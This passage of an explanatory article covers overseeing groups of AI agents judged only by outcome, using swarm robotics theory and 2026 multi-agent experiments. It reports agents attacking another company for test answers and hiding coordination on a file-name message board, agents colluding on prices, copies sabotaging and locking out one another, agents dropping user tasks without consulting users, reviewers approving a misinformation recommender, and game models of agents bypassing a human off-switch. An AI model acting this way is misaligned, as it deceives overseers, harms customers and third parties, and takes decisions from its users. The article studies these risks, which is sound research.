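# Overseeing groups of AI agents when only the collective outcome can be judged: evidence from swarm robotics

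## What does it mean to oversee a group by its outcome alone?

A multi-agent system is a group of robots or programs that act in a shared environment, each choosing its own actions. Engineers use such groups for work that one machine would do slowly or not at all, such as searching a disaster area or monitoring a large stretch of sea. The overseer is the person, institution or sometimes program that judges the group and can correct, retrain or stop it. Overseers often have a good view of what the group achieved but see very little of what each member did. Oversight by outcome alone is the extreme case, in which the overseer receives only the group's result.

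Swarm robotics has come close to overseeing groups by outcome alone for more than two decades. *Swarm robotics* (Şahin, 2005) defined the field as the study of how to design large numbers of relatively simple robots so that a desired collective behaviour arises from their interactions with one another and their surroundings. The designer writes rules for the individual robot and then judges the swarm. Most of this experience comes from simulators and laboratories, and *Recent trends in robot learning and evolution for swarm robotics* (Kuckling, 2023) found no real-world application yet. But companies that run thousands of language-model programs on one task now face much the same difficulty.

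### The basic terms

An *agent* is a robot or program that senses its surroundings and chooses its own actions. Its *controller* (in machine learning, its policy) is the rule or neural network that determines the agent's actions from what it senses. For example, in *Environment induced emergence of collective behaviour in evolving swarms with limited sensing* (van Diggelen, Luo and colleagues, 2022), simulated robots had to move towards higher values of some quantity, such as light, while sensing only the value at their own position. Every tenth of a second, the controller took in nine numbers (that local value, plus the distance and relative heading of the nearest neighbour in each of four directions) and returned a forward speed and a turn.

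A *swarm* is a group of agents that coordinate by local interaction, with no central controller. Kuckling adds that in the usual robotic case, the members are simple relative to their task and no role depends on a single robot. People also use the word more loosely. In *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms*, Vega and Nowzari (2025) compare more than 75,000 rubber ducks floating down a river in Chicago, a drone show that draws a bird in the sky, and a flock of starlings. Most people call the starlings a swarm, but not the ducks. Engineers tend to include the drones because the coordination succeeds, while biologists and psychologists exclude them because of how the picture was produced. Vega and Nowzari also hold that the process determines whether a group is a swarm. If they are right, an overseer who sees only the picture in the sky cannot tell whether a swarm made it.

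*Emergent behaviour* is a group-level pattern that no single agent's controller specifies. The standard example is Boids, a simulation of flocking. *LLM-Powered Swarms* (Rahman, Schranz and Hayat, 2025) restates its three rules: each agent steers away from neighbours that are too close, moves towards the average position of those nearby, and matches their average velocity. A flock forms even though none of the rules describes one. Researchers disagree over whether the pattern must also surprise an observer. The definition used here does not require surprise, and neither does the one in *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

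The *group score* is one number that rates the result of the whole group. Researchers in evolutionary computing call it global fitness, and those in reinforcement learning call it team reward. In the light-seeking task, van Diggelen and colleagues averaged the light value under each robot over all robots and the whole run, then divided by the highest possible value, so every score falls between 0 and 1. They deliberately let robots that climb towards the light together earn the same score as robots that get there alone, because they did not want to reward togetherness directly.

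### From genotype to score

In evolutionary swarm robotics an algorithm breeds controllers by keeping and varying the ones that score well. A five-link chain connects what the algorithm can change to what it can measure:

genotype → controller → individual behaviour → group behaviour → score

In the light-seeking task, the genotype is a list of eighteen numbers. These become the weights of a neural network, the controller, and every robot receives an identical copy. Each copy controls one robot, making it turn left, speed up or hold back from a neighbour. The robots' movements make up a group behaviour, perhaps a loose cluster drifting towards the light, and the score measures that behaviour. Van Diggelen and colleagues point out that ordinary evolutionary computing has only three links (genotype, phenotype, fitness), and the evolution of a single robot has four. A swarm adds a fifth, group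 behaviour, which causes much of the difficulty.

The other steps are manageable. An engineer can load eighteen numbers into a network, compute its output for any input, and calculate a score from the robots' positions. The step from individual to group behaviour is harder because nobody can fix the inputs in advance. What one robot senses depends on where its neighbours are, and their positions depend on what they sensed a moment earlier, including that robot. A slight change to the shared controller can alter every robot's next move, and so its next input, ten times a second for the whole run.

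Birattari, Ligot and colleagues (2019) conclude in *Automatic Off-Line Design of Robot Swarms* that, except in special cases, a designer cannot derive the rules each robot should follow from the desired collective behaviour. *Modelling and Control of Spatial Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) reaches the same conclusion from control theory. Many specific solutions exist, but no general method translates a specification for the group into instructions for its members.

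When a swarm only has to pick one of a few options, equations can sometimes predict the collective result from the individual robots' settings. The light-seeking task is not of that kind. A robot that has no memory and senses only the light level beneath it cannot work out on its own which way the light increases. Every controller would therefore fail if tested on a single robot, including those that succeed in a group.

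### One number, many possible causes

The overseer's position fits in one line. For a group of *N* agents,

*s* = *G*(*c*₁, *c*₂, …, *c*ₙ, *e*, *ξ*), with *n* = *N*,

where *s* is the group score, the *c*'s are the agents' controllers, *e* is the environment and *ξ* stands for chance: starting positions, sensor noise, which robot happens to meet which. *G* is everything in between, all the interactions plus the scoring rule. Anyone with a good simulator can run *G* forwards. The overseer's problem runs backwards, from *s* to the *c*'s, and *G* has no inverse, since a great many combinations of controllers, surroundings and luck end in the same number.

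How hard it is to judge individual controllers from the group's score depends on the team. In a clone team, all *N* members run the same controller, so the overseer has only one unknown controller to learn about and can do so by averaging the scores of many runs. In a mixed team, whose members run different controllers, averaging still reduces the effect of luck, but the overseer has only one average score from which to judge *N* unknown controllers.

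Suppose ten robots have to collect 100 items, and the score is the number of items in the store at the end of the day. In group A, every robot brings ten. In group B, nine robots bring eleven each and the tenth brings one. Both groups score 100, so an overseer who sees only the score cannot tell them apart. There are about 4.3 trillion ways to divide 100 identical items among ten robots, and all of them give the same score.

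If the nine busy robots in group B would have done as well without the tenth, the group could lose that robot and still deliver 99 items, and its owner is paying for a machine that does almost nothing. But even a count for each robot would not show why the tenth brought in only one item. It may have a worn gripper. It may be free-riding, which means sharing in the group's reward while contributing less than it could. Or it may have spent the day pushing obstacles out of the way, and without it the others would have managed only eight items each. Working out what it really contributed is a separate problem, which researchers call credit assignment.

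### Why overseers fall back on the outcome

An overseer may have only the outcome to judge because the members are hard to inspect directly. Robots in a swarm sense and communicate locally and, according to the robotics laboratory IRIDIA, have no access to global information, so no central record builds up by itself. An outsider can film the robots, but film shows only their positions. Vega and Nowzari imagine coming across six agents that circle a point at constant speed. The observer can calculate their average speed, their centre and how round the circle is, and can correctly label the behaviour "milling", but has no access to the controllers and internal states behind it.

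In other cases the record exists but nobody can interpret it, even when it is as short as the eighteen evolved numbers in the light-seeking task. Kuckling describes neural networks of this sort as black-box controllers, and Jin and colleagues object that learned controllers offer little explanation of why a collective pattern appears or how it changes into another. Agents that write in plain language are easier to follow, but this may not last. Will Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, warns that training agents to communicate within tight length limits may make their messages harder to interpret (Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, August 2026).

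Large groups of language-model agents produce far too many records for people to read them all, though a person could read any one of them.

### Ten thousand agents and one proof

A *language-model agent* is an agent whose choices come from a large language model that can use tools and send messages. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a model plus a harness, the ordinary code that calls the model in a loop, runs its tools and tracks its state.

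In September 2026 OpenAI put groups of AI agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the group that succeeded had on the order of 10,000 agents running at once. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their group. About 88 hours after the first launch, they had a proof that the equations can break down. It took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and verify it. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

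Work on this one problem generated 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) of output. One person working full time would need nearly four years to read the messages at ten seconds each, and more than three thousand years to read the whole output at an ordinary speed. The result is about as easy to judge as an outcome can be, because the proof either passes the checker or fails it.

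Even so, the check covers only the outcome. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, had been working on a closely related problem, and a dispute over credit followed. OpenAI states that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release, but that it cannot rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. Checking the proof in Lean doesn't help resolve the dispute, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on where its ideas came from.

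OpenAI did not rely on the outcome alone either. It monitored and isolated the agents, and gave different groups different versions of the problem. After nearly 100 agents had settled a similar question about the Euler equations, which describe flow without viscosity, it moved agents from other problems to this one. It also used its program Codex to gather the most useful insights from each group and pass them to the others. A robot swarm has no central point from which anyone could do this.

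Individual language-model agents also differ from swarm robots. A swarm robot may exchange simple signals with its neighbours or, in the light-seeking task, just sense where they are, whereas language-model agents can send one another whole arguments. The light-seeking robots react to the present moment, but a harness can give an agent notes and a memory of earlier steps. Swarm robots are simple by design, while one language-model agent can search the literature, write a program and try a proof, so testing a single agent reveals more than testing a single robot would. An agent's messages and outputs can also be logged, so for such groups missing records are less of a problem than having too many to read.

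The two kinds of group also differ in how long they take to run. Rahman and colleagues ran Boids both with ordinary code and with a language model applying each rule. With only three simulated birds, five time steps and thirty trials, the ordinary version took 3.5 seconds and the language-model version took 1,054 seconds, roughly 300 times as long. The language-model version was also worse at keeping the birds together without crowding. Prices and speeds have changed since, but the gap matters for any method that has to run a group thousands of times to learn from its scores.

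Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that a group of agents may be unsafe even if each agent is safe. Anthropic's experiments with groups of agents support this warning.

### The overseer's three jobs

Overseers shape agents, detect trouble and trace its cause, and a group score is not equally useful for each job.

Shaping means changing the controllers, prompts or training so that the group does better. The score is very useful for this, because trial and error only requires knowing which of two versions scored higher. An evolutionary algorithm can improve a clone team for many generations without anyone understanding why one controller scores higher than another.

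Detecting trouble is harder, because trouble doesn't always lower the score. Group B brings in its 100 items every day even though one robot is nearly idle. Anderson describes a much worse case from 2026, in which OpenAI agents attacked another company, Hugging Face, to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. The agents coordinated through a hidden message board made of file names. OpenAI cleared the board once without noticing what it was, and the agents eventually set it up again. OpenAI had deliberately switched off monitoring for these tests, so the case is poor evidence about how well monitors work, but it suggests that people notice little of what agents do when nobody is watching the agents themselves.

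Tracing starts once the overseer knows that something is wrong. If group A delivers 60 items tomorrow, the shortfall is obvious. Four robots may have broken down, one may have blocked the entrance to the store for half the afternoon, or the items may have lain farther apart than usual, in which case no robot is at fault. Each cause calls for a different response, but the overseer can't tell from a score of 60 which one occurred.

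## Can a group's behaviour be predicted from its members?

An overseer who will see only the group's result could examine each agent alone beforehand and infer how the agents will behave together. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, point out that most safety research on language models considers only individual models. Such research is a good guide to groups only if well-behaved agents make a well-behaved group. This is sometimes true, but theory and experiments both provide counterexamples.

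### The cost of predicting a robot team

In *Putting it together*, Wareham and Vardy (2017) asked whether a fast algorithm could check or design teams of construction robots. Their robots move on a grid of squares, and each has a few internal states with rules attached. For example, a rule might make a robot add a piece to the structure and step north if the square to its east is already part of the structure. The robots' sensors and movements never fail. In one example, nine identical robots, each with three states, work on a grid of 70 squares. Each robot moves back and forth between two walls until it meets the end of a growing line, then adds a square to the line and leaves.

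Verification means deciding whether a given team will build the requested structure from a given start in a given environment. Doing this by mathematical proof is called formal verification. Controller design means finding a controller that will let the team succeed, and environment design means finding a layout of squares in which a given team will succeed.

Wareham and Vardy proved that all three problems are *intractable* if P ≠ NP, a conjecture most computer scientists believe. A problem is intractable if no efficient algorithm solves every case of it. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size, *n*. For an input of size 100, an algorithm that takes *n*³ steps needs a million, whereas one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 1.3 × 10³⁰. The proofs concern the hardest cases, and anyone with a computer can still predict what the nine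 robots will do by simulating them.

*Creating Teams of Simple Agents for Specified Tasks* (Wareham, 2022) shows how a group can be hard to predict even though each member is easy to predict on its own. All the robots in the proof run the same controller, have only one internal state (and so no memory) and never change their surroundings. A single robot's next move depends only on where it stands, so on a grid of 70 squares it must stop or start repeating itself within 70 moves.

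In the team, the robots also react to one another. Most of them each represent a statement, which is true or false depending on the robot's position, and the team steps through every combination like the wheels of an odometer. Another robot checks each combination against a list of logical conditions and moves onto the goal square if all of them are met. Fifty statements have about 10¹⁵ combinations. Predicting whether that robot ever reaches the goal means finding out whether any combination meets all the conditions, a classic problem that nobody knows how to solve quickly in every case.

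A lone robot can be just as hard to predict if it can change the squares it visits, because it can then use the grid as a memory. The theorems therefore don't establish how much harder groups usually are to predict than individuals. But they show that agents without memories of their own can form a shared memory just by reacting to each other's positions.

A deadline makes verification easier. If a team that moves in step has to finish within a modest number of moves, a computer can simulate the whole run and check the result. Designing controllers or environments remains intractable even with a deadline. Assuming a second widely believed conjecture, no efficient randomised algorithm can solve either design problem with a probability of at least two thirds on every case. This limit also applies to evolutionary algorithms, which may still find good controllers but can't guarantee finding them.

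Restricting the team to clones, which all run the same controller, does help. If the designer picks controllers from a ready-made library and the team has a deadline, the designer can test every clone team by trying each controller in turn. Wareham proved that the problem becomes intractable as soon as the team mixes two controllers. With a library of two and a team of 100, there are two clone teams to test but about 1.3 × 10³⁰ ways to assign the controllers. Wareham notes that a large number of options doesn't prove a problem is hard, because a clever algorithm can sometimes avoid checking them all.

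For teams that move in step, verification and environment design also become tractable when the grid has few squares and few kinds of square. Controller design does too if the robots also have few internal states. "Tractable" has a weaker meaning here. The fastest-growing part of the running time depends only on the restricted quantities, so it stays fixed as the rest of the input grows, but it can still be enormous. For example, a grid of 70 squares of two kinds has about 10²¹ possible layouts to try.

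In *Environmental Sensing Options for Robot Teams*, Wareham and Vardy (2022) added that choosing a mixed team is tractable when both the team and the library are small. They also found much the same pattern for robots that follow something like a scent as for robots that see. But the three original problems remain intractable even when the team's size, the robots' sensing range and the structure's size are all limited at once.

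The hardness results assume a perfect grid, which real robots don't have. They also apply to any method that must handle a wider class of cases, such as three-dimensional grids or unreliable sensors, as long as that class includes the simple cases. They don't automatically apply to robots that move continuously, and Wareham and Vardy say they do not yet know which of their conclusions hold for such robots. The theorems give even less direct guidance about language-model agents, because nobody has a short list of rules for such an agent. Experiments are needed to find out how often groups of these agents surprise people who know the members.

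### Biases that a single agent does not show

In the *naming game*, two randomly chosen members of a population each pick a word from a short list. Both gain points if the words match and lose a smaller number if they differ. The game repeats with other random pairs, and each agent remembers its last few encounters. Nobody rewards the population for agreeing, yet populations usually end up using one word.

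Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had groups of language-model agents play this game. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) reports that the groups reached agreement and favoured certain words even when single agents had no preference between them.

Flint and colleagues then varied the size of the group. They used four models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and Qwen's QwQ-32B) and eleven pairs of words, chosen because earlier work had found them prone to bias. All members of a population ran the same model. The team measured an agent's individual bias by its first choice, when its memory was still empty, and the collective bias by how often 1,000 populations settled on each word. To make this many runs feasible, they recorded how likely each model was to choose each word after every possible memory, and simulated the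 agents from these records. The simulations closely matched runs of the actual models.

In populations of 24, the group's bias could differ from the individual's. With the pair "American" and "Mexican", GPT-4o and Llama populations exaggerated a preference that single agents already had. With "White" and "African", single agents were neutral but the populations leaned towards "African". With "straight" and "gay", single Llama agents preferred "straight", but populations of six or more tended to settle on "gay". The direction of the group's bias also depended on the model. For "her" and "his", single agents behaved almost identically across the four models, yet Qwen and Phi populations settled on "her" and the other two on "his".

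Larger groups settled on the same word more consistently across runs. As the GPT-4o population grew over four sizes, the share of runs ending in "African" rose from 63% to 72%, 98% and 100%. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents, for Llama with "short" and "tall", to about 10,000, for Qwen with "Black" and "White". In a small group, the word that gains an early lead by chance usually wins, but in a large group such accidents cancel out and small tendencies in how agents react to their memories decide the result. A test on a few dozen agents can therefore poorly predict how ten thousand copies would behave.

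For very large populations, though, Flint and colleagues could predict the result with an equation:

d*x*ₖ/d*t* = −*x*ₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ *x*ᵢ *x*ⱼ *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*)

Here *x*ₖ is the share of agents with memory *k*, and *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*) is the probability that an agent with memory *i* will have memory *k* after meeting an agent with memory *j*. The first term counts agents leaving memory *k*, and the double sum counts those arriving. The simulations matched the equation's predictions above a certain population size.

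So the behaviour of these groups follows from that of their members. Testing only an agent's first choice is misleading, because the bias comes from how the agent reacts to later encounters. When agents have only two words and a short memory, researchers can list every possible memory. An agent that has read a long document and exchanged a hundred messages has far too many possible memories to list, and its partners are rarely chosen at random. The naming game is an artificial setting that shows how a bias can arise, but not how often it does in deployed systems.

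### Organisations that lose a constraint

Shen and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, studied agents doing something closer to office work. They compared a single agent with what they call an AI organisation, in which agents running the same model have different roles and work towards a common goal. They wrote twelve tasks in which a business goal conflicts with ethics.

Ten tasks were requests to a consultancy, modelled on cases in which US federal agencies had taken action against companies. In one, a regional bank wants to grow and raise its profit margins, which a real lender had done through discriminatory lending. The organisation's directors, specialists and interns emailed one another and produced a single proposal. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers gave the single agent the list of roles and asked it to imagine the deliberations. A language model graded the proposals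 for business value and, separately, against principles from Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models.

The other two tasks involved writing software. One team of agents built a news recommender from data in which false articles attracted more views. Another wrote a policy for treating intensive-care patients, where treatment cost eight times as much as discharge but missing a case of sepsis could be fatal. In both tasks, the researchers could run the finished program and count the false articles or missed cases.

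With Claude Opus 4.1, the organisations scored higher on business goals and lower on ethics than single agents. In the consultancy tasks, the ethics gap was 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1. Because a language model might reward cautious wording, the researchers also asked people to rate 74 proposals by the consequences of carrying them out. People gave the organisations' proposals an average of 0.38 and the single agents' 0.72, while the model's averages were 0.42 and 0.85, so people also saw a large gap, though a smaller one than the model did. The raters were crowdworkers, not ethicists.

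Single agents also refused more tasks, and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score. This accounts for only part of the gap, which shrank from 2.92 to 2.27 points on the original seven-point scale when refusals were excluded.

Reading the transcripts suggests why the organisations did worse, though this explanation is less certain than the scores. A manager split the job into pieces, and an agent working on a financial projection or a web search seldom considered the ethics of the whole plan. Some agents raised concerns, but colleagues ignored their emails and later stopped writing to them, so the final proposal came from agents who had gone along with the plan. In the software tasks, reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the work. One reviewer approved a recommender that maximised misinformation, although it had written a more balanced algorithm itself.

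The organisation's structure made little difference across 90 versions with 3 to 16 agents, but the choice of model mattered a lot. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap fell to 0.05 in the consultancy tasks and from 0.15 to 0.01 in the sepsis task. It stayed at 0.14 for the news recommender, because single agents and organisations improved by the same amount. Shen and colleagues found no general gap with two OpenAI models. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both as a single agent and in an organisation, and GPT-5-mini had trouble sending emails in the right format.

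The researchers picked tasks in which profit and ethics conflict, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about ordinary office work. But the study does show that a group of safe agents can be unsafe. An overseer who had tested Opus 4.1 alone on the same tasks would have expected much better proposals than the organisation delivered.

### Prices, queues and conflicting tasks

The agents in these organisations shared a goal, but Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments in which agents competed or got in each other's way.

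In one Anthropic experiment, three to eight agents sold goods that they had all bought at the same wholesale price, and each was told to maximise its own profit. Economists call this a Bertrand game. Its textbook outcome is a price war that pushes prices towards cost, because customers buy from the cheapest seller. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, they still matched prices to the penny by watching the public listings. Maximising profit is an ordinary instruction for one seller, and the harm to customers appears only when several sellers follow it together.

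In another experiment, agents managed job queues for a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs, about one for every 20,000 requests. Retrying after a rejection does little harm when only one agent does it.

The agents made this worse by thinking alike. In a separate test, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time chose the same name for their branch of a software project. People in the same position would probably have varied more. Anthropic expects agents in real use to differ more than its test agents did, because they will have different histories and come from different companies. *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* reports conformity and collusion-like coordination in other settings, and concludes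 that safeguards on individual agents are not enough to prevent either.

The most serious conduct came from agents with conflicting tasks. Anthropic had three copies of a model rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling any of them about the others. Each run lasted four hours, and there were 120 runs for each model. Copies of every model soon treated the others as deliberate saboteurs. They stopped one another's programs, locked one another out of the shared machine and disguised their own software. Each agent's task was harmless, and no outsider was attacking the agents.

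How the conflicts ended depended on the model. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never reached a settlement. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. In many of the runs that ended well, the agents apologised, removed their harmful code and asked a human to step in. But even copies of the more capable Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 sometimes locked the others out before making peace.

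Agents can also end a conflict without consulting their overseer. In several runs, copies of Mythos 5 held a tournament to see which language gave the fastest program, and the losers conceded and gave up the tasks their users had set them. This was more orderly than sabotage, but the agents made a decision that belonged to their users.

Anthropic modelled this experiment on behaviour it had seen in real use, but the setting was artificial because it forced a conflict and provided no manager to resolve it. The pricing game and the job queue were also artificial. They show what can happen under particular rules but not how common it is.

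### The off-switch game

An overseer who can't predict a group may still hope to stop it. AI safety researchers call an agent *corrigible* if it lets people oversee, correct and shut it down. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed a simple model of this in 2017, the off-switch game. An agent can act at once, switch itself off, or wait for a human, who either approves the action or switches the agent off. The action is worth *u* to both of them and being off is worth 0, but only the human knows *u*.

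Suppose the agent thinks there is a 60% chance that *u* is 10 and a 40% chance that it is −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the agent waits, a human who never errs will approve the action if *u* is 10 and block it if *u* is −10, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The agent's uncertainty therefore gives it a reason to leave the human in charge.

Human error weakens this reason. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, assume that the human approves an action with probability e^(*u*/β) / (e^(*u*/β) + 1), where a larger β means more mistakes. If β is 1, the human approves an action worth 1 about 73% of the time. When the agent's belief about *u* follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², it will wait only if

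|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β).

In words, the agent defers as long as it is uncertain enough compared with how good or bad it expects the action to be.

Agrawal and colleagues then add a second agent. In their example, each agent controls one advertising campaign, and a single manager can stop either of them. An agent can launch its campaign without permission, scrap it, or wait for the manager to decide. If both campaigns run, they share a budget, and the joint value is 0.4*u*₁ + 0.6*u*₂. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48, each with a variance of 1, and β is 1. The table shows the average value each agent expects from each combination of choices, with agent 1's value first.

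| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 scraps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 scraps | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

Each agent would accept the manager's control if it were alone. If agent 2 has scrapped its campaign, agent 1 expects 0.49 from waiting and 0.48 from launching, so it waits. The same is true of agent 2 if agent 1 has scrapped its campaign.

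If both agents are waiting, agent 1 can raise its expected value from 0.39 to 0.41 by launching. Once it does, agent 2 expects 0.03 from waiting but 0.10 from launching, so it launches too. Going back to waiting would then lower agent 1's expected value from −0.10 to −0.18. Both launching is the only Nash equilibrium here, meaning a combination of choices in which neither agent would gain by changing only its own. Both agents end up bypassing the manager, and each expects less than if both had waited.

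The shared budget causes agent 1 to go ahead instead of deferring. Once agent 2 has launched, agent 1's campaign changes the total by 0.4 × (*u*₁ − *u*₂), which agent 1 estimates has a mean of 0.38 and a variance of 0.32. If agent 1 were the only agent, the mean would be 0.48 and the variance 1. The expected gain has fallen by about a fifth and the variance by about two thirds, so agent 1 is no longer uncertain enough to defer. With a variance of 0.32, it would defer only if the expected gain were at most 0.16.

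The example depends on the manager making mistakes. If the manager never did, and the agents knew the true values, each agent would do at least as well by waiting as by doing anything else, whatever the other agent did. In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues give a case that doesn't depend on sharing a budget. Two countries' AI systems detect the same cyber threat. If both wait for human approval, each gets 6, and if both act, each gets 3. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the other gets 2. A system therefore does best by waiting if it expects its rival to wait, and by acting if it expects its rival to act. If the systems distrust each other, both could act without approval, even though each would have waited if the other had been switched off.

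These are mathematical models, not experiments with language models. The agents choose simultaneously, can't communicate and never revise their beliefs. Communication might help them agree to wait, but it would also let them deceive each other.

### When contributions add up

Agrawal and colleagues also prove that if the value of several actions together is the sum of their separate values, agents that would each wait alone will wait as a group, however many there are. This is because one agent's action then has no effect on what another gains by waiting. The result can fail if the values do not add exactly. Suppose an agent expects 0.4 from its own action, with β and the variance both 1, so that it would wait alone. If acting together brings an extra 0.15, its expected gain rises to 0.55, above the limit of 0.5, and it may act without permission.

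Some real work is nearly additive, and groups can do well at it. Anthropic had 45 agents search 15 open-source projects for security flaws, sharing a forum and reviewing each other's findings. They found 266 flaws while producing 27 million tokens. Agents using the same model that independently searched assigned parts of the code found 21 flaws while producing 6.5 million tokens. The group members built tools and specialised, and one member missing a flaw didn't spoil the others' work.

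The comparison somewhat overstates the group's performance, because about half of the flaws the group found were outside the core code, and the independent agents were restricted to that code. Within the core code, the two methods found about the same number of flaws per token. The flaws were mostly different, with only 12 found by both methods, so an overseer would find more by using both.

Groups do much worse when the result depends on combining what different members know. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as which person to hire. The facts shared by all four agents favoured the wrong option, while the facts known to only one agent favoured the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85% of 400 trials, and groups of the other models did so in 17% to 36%. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

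## How are swarm controllers evolved from one score for the group?

Designers who can't predict a swarm's behavior from that of its individual robots can still improve it by trial and error, which evolutionary algorithms automate. These algorithms need a simulator, a score and a lot of computing time, but no theory of how the robots' actions combine.

### The loop, step by step

EvoStick is a typical evolutionary method that its designers built as a benchmark for other methods. *AutoMoDe-Chocolate* (Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues, 2015) describes how EvoStick designs controllers for e-pucks, two-wheeled robots about seven centimetres across.

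1. Write the controller as a list of numbers. In EvoStick, a neural network turns 24 sensor values into two wheel speeds, and 50 numbers define the network. The algorithm starts with 100 random lists.
2. Take one list, build its network and copy it into every robot of a simulated swarm.
3. Run the simulation.
4. Give the swarm's result a single score. In one task, robots have to gather in a shelter, and the score adds up the number of robots inside it at each moment.
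5. Repeat the run from different starting positions, ten times in all, and average the scores so that luck matters less.
6. When all 100 lists have an average score, keep the best 20.
7. Make 80 new lists by copying the survivors and adding a random amount, usually small, to each number.
8. Return to step 2 with the new set of 100. Each round is a generation, and the algorithm stops after a fixed number of them. It then tests the last generation again and picks the list with the highest average.

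In most of the notable studies, the robots run identical controllers and the score rates the swarm as a whole, according to a review by Francesca and Birattari (2016), *Automatic Design of Robot Swarms*. Each generation has between 50 and 200 candidate controllers, and each candidate most often gets ten runs.

Because the swarm is a clone team, the whole score applies to one list, and the algorithm doesn't have to divide the credit. The robots may still contribute unequally, for example if one starts beside the shelter and another gets stuck behind a wall. The algorithm can ignore these differences because they come from the robots' circumstances, which change from run to run. The drawback is that every robot must follow the same rule, even where a mixed team might do better.

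### One evaluation in numbers

van Diggelen, De Carlo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of specialized Collective Behaviors in Evolving Heterogeneous Swarms*, returned to the light-seeking task. Instead of copying one network into every robot, as van Diggelen and colleagues had done in 2022, they split a swarm of 20 into two groups of ten, which they coloured green and red, and gave each group its own network.

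A candidate is a list of 36 numbers. The first 18 set the output layer of the green network, and the other 18 set that of the red network. The researchers chose the remaining connections at random at the start and never changed them. To test a candidate, the simulator places the 20 robots at random in a three-metre square 12 metres from the brightest point and runs them for ten minutes.

Suppose that at one moment the green robots are where the light level is 102 and the red robots are where it is 51. The swarm's average is 76.5, and dividing that by the highest possible level, 255, gives 0.30. The simulator repeats this calculation throughout the run and averages the results. A perfect score of 1 would require all 20 robots to be on top of each other at the brightest point for the entire run.

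Each candidate gets three runs, and its final score is the median, or middle value. The researchers used the median so that a lucky, unrepeatable run would count for less. Suppose one candidate scores 0.36, 0.12 and 0.41, and another scores 0.10, 0.12 and 0.80. The second has the higher mean, 0.34 against 0.30, only because of one excellent run, while the first has the higher median, 0.36 against 0.12.

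Each robot updates its wheel speeds ten times a second, so the three runs contain 360,000 individual decisions, and the algorithm receives one score for all of them.

This study's algorithm, CMA-ES, keeps a probability distribution over possible lists instead of a fixed set of survivors. It draws 30 lists, scores them, and adjusts the distribution to make lists like the best ones more likely. One search lasted 100 generations, or 9,000 runs and 1,500 hours of simulated driving. The researchers repeated the search ten times and studied the best controller they found.

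### Roles that the score did not mention

In that controller, the red robots tended to line up with each other and were better at following the light where it was faint. The green robots were less coordinated but packed tightly around the brightest point, whereas a swarm of only red robots circled it at a distance. The researchers describe the red group as explorers and the green group as greedier.

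To find out whether the swarm needed both, the researchers changed the mix and tested each version 60 times from several distances. The table gives some of the average scores.

| Starting distance | All green | 15 green, 5 red | 10 green, 10 red | 5 green, 15 red | All red |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| 9 m | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| 12 m | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
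| 15 m | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.12 |

At the brightest point, the red robots only lower the score. Starting 12 metres away, as the swarm did during evolution, an even mix of the two groups scores higher than either group alone.

The score contained no reward for cooperating or for dividing the work. It applied to the whole list of 36 numbers, so the algorithm did not need to calculate each group's contribution. It favoured a change to the red network whenever the complete swarm did better, even if red robots on their own would have done worse. Since the swarm had to both find the light and stay there, two networks that were good at different parts of the job could outscore two similar ones.

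The researchers set the division into two groups of ten themselves, so only the roles emerged. Their mixing test also used networks that had evolved as partners. The test doesn't show that two networks are better than one, because a single network evolved to control all 20 robots might have learned both jobs.

Once van Diggelen and colleagues knew the roles, they put both networks into every robot, which switched between them according to the local light level. A robot used the green network all the time in bright light, three quarters of the time in medium light, and half the time in dim light. Across six tests with different swarm sizes and light patterns, the average score rose from 0.40 to 0.45. The gain was statistically clear for each swarm size but not for the new light patterns taken separately.

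### What the first swarm-bots learned
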